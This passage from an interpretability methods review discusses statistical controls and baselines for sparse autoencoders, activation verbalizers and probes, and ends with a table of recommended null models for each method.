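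Researchers can remove a known input statistic from the analysis instead of comparing a trained model with a random one. Dooms and Wilhelm (2024), in *Tokenized SAEs*, did this for the identity of the current token. They estimated that, in a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs.

They attribute this to the training text, in which many short sequences are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one. An autoencoder reduces its average error most by memorizing the common sequences, and in GPT-2 small the last three tokens are usually enough to approximate an activation vector well.

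Their tokenized autoencoder adds a lookup table that contains one vector T(t) for each token t in the vocabulary:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec + T(t)

T(t) starts close to the activation the language model produces for t with no preceding text, and training then adjusts it. The encoder is unchanged. Latents can still respond to single tokens, but reproducing what the table already supplies has little benefit.

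On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each autoencoder, without knowing its design, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average for TopK autoencoders was 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it. They call these ratings preliminary because the sample was small.

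The table also helped on the larger Pythia-1.4B. At layer 12, replacing the activations with the reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss by 7.6% with an ordinary autoencoder and 4.5% with a tokenized one. At layer 20, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. These autoencoders trained on only 70 million tokens, so longer training could change the gap.

The method can remove some learned computation along with input statistics, and it leaves some input statistics in place. The table entries come from a trained model, so the entry for "Paris" may include facts about Paris that the model learned and retrieved in its early layers. A researcher who keeps only the latents would miss those facts. The table covers only single tokens, so it does not remove the statistics of common token pairs. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest adding longer sequences, which would require an efficient way to store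 a much larger table.

### Text-only baselines for descriptions in words

Some recent methods use one language model, the verbalizer, to describe the activations of another, the target. A researcher inserts the target's activations into the verbalizer and prompts it with a question such as "What currency does this country use?" The answer "dollar" could come from what the target learned in training, or the verbalizer could infer from the activations that the text mentioned the United States and supply the currency from its own training.

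Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving the verbalizer the original text instead of the activations. They compared two methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations at all the tokens in a layer. Patchscopes uses an untrained verbalizer and the activation at a single token. The questions covered six kinds of fact, and the target and the verbalizer started as copies of the same model:

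| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracies, and LIT did beat the text-only baseline on some kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. Part of that advantage may come from the scoring, which counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, because LIT trains the verbalizer to answer briefly.

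The baseline shows that a verbalizer could answer from the text alone. To test whether the activations preserve enough of the text, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct it from Llama's layer 15 activations, then asked an ordinary Llama the same questions about the reconstruction. That Llama's accuracy averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT. The result fits Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that a transformer's internal representations identify its input, and shows that a trained model can recover much of the text in practice.

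A better test needs facts that only the target has learned. The team invented people with made-up attributes, such as a favourite drink, and trained the target on their biographies. When both the names and the attributes were fictional, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them.

They also ran the reverse experiment, training the verbalizer but not the target on such people. A faithful description of the target should contain none of the attributes, but accuracy was between 12% and 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in the dataset, so some of these answers may have been correct by chance. Even so, the values came from the verbalizer's training, not from the target.

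These results show that a benchmark of general knowledge cannot demonstrate that a verbalizer reads information in activations beyond the text. Activations may still contain such information, and some verbalizer may be able to read it. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs on which the two models give different answers, then checking whether the verbalizer's answer changes to the target's when it receives the target's activations.

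*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a verbalizer on several kinds of question and evaluates it on tasks whose answers are absent from the input text. The verbalizer therefore can't answer just by recovering the text, though it could still draw on its own knowledge if the answer is guessable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say that text inversion still makes these systems hard to evaluate. They released an evaluation set, AObench, and report that their changes to training improved capabilities only marginally.

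Good reconstruction of a model's activations can also reflect the input text rather than learned computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method from Anthropic in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and a second turns the description back into an activation. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a version trained as a control explained 70% of the variance in the activations of a Qwen model. But the second model could reconstruct an activation well from a description that just quotes the text that produced it. A useful baseline would give the second model the text, or its last few words, and measure how much variance it could explain without a description of anything the Qwen model had computed.

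### How far researchers use these controls

Random networks have served as controls for sparse autoencoders since at least 2023. Heap and colleagues credit Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic with an early comparison, in which auto-interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare the way most words are. The control therefore has to be repeated for each new model or dataset.

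Some 2026 papers routinely include several null models. Mahner and colleagues compared vision models with noise, pixels and untrained networks, and also shuffled the order of the images to measure how much agreement arises by chance. They needed the shuffle because their image scores are never negative, so even unrelated dimensions have some positive similarity.

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for concepts in the signs of single entries of the residual stream. For each of 175 concepts, they measured how well the best single entry separated tokens such as animal names from the rest of the vocabulary. Because this method picks the best of thousands of entries, the chance score is well above the usual 0.5. They estimated it by repeating the search with random sets of 50 tokens, 95% of which scored below about 0.65. The real concepts averaged between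 0.85 and 0.88 in the four trained language models. With random weights, the concepts scored between 0.60 and 0.68, close to the random sets, and at most 11 were detectable.

Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the structure requires training. Their control, a randomly initialized model, supports this but doesn't show which part of the model has to be trained. The embeddings of "cat" and "dog" are unrelated in such a model, so no concept could appear. By combining the signs of several entries in the trained embeddings, the researchers detected the concepts almost perfectly without using any layers. Applying random layers to trained embeddings would be a better control for claims about the later layers.

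These examples do not establish how common such controls are. A count of published papers, like the one Bennett and colleagues made for fMRI, would be better evidence. At least for verbalizers, researchers began using benchmarks before anyone had checked them against the text alone.

Computing time is one reason to skip a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that rotations, shuffled labels and re-initialized blocks don't require retraining the network, that they often need no more than one extra pass through it, and that 20 random draws are enough for a test. This is true for small probes. But each random draw of a language model needs its own sparse autoencoder, and Korznikov and colleagues report that each of theirs took about 12 hours to train on a single high-end processor. Twenty draws would take ten days on one processor, so papers on autoencoders usually have to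 rely on a few random models and report the size of the difference without a p-value.

Another objection is that better methods will solve these problems without more statistics. The paper answers that many of the improvements so far, such as limited-capacity probes, are themselves statistical remedies. It also accepts that its framework isn't meant for exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses. A researcher can browse latents for ideas without comparing them against 20 random networks, but needs a control before publishing one as a learned concept.

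### Recommended controls

The table lists a few controls for each method, along with the work that proposed them or first used them in the form described here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which null they use, because different nulls test different claims.

| Method | Controls | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | The same probe and data on random networks | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
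| | Random labels that stay fixed for each word | Hewitt and Liang |
| | The number of bits needed to send the labels | Voita and Titov |
| Sparse autoencoders | Norm-matched random models, with and without trained embeddings | Heap and colleagues |
| | Autoencoders with frozen random parts | Korznikov and colleagues |
| | A lookup table for tokens | Dooms and Wilhelm |
| Saliency maps | Randomized weights and networks trained on shuffled labels | Adebayo and colleagues |
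| Brain scores | Simple properties of the text, such as length and position, fitted first | Feghhi and colleagues |
| Circuits | Tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, contains it and has no unnecessary parts | Shi and colleagues |
| | The same search on random networks, and a report of all the explanations that fit | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Causal alignment | The same alignment map on an untrained network, tested on new names | Sutter and colleagues |
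| Descriptions in words | A verbalizer that sees only the text, and facts that only the target knows | Li and colleagues |
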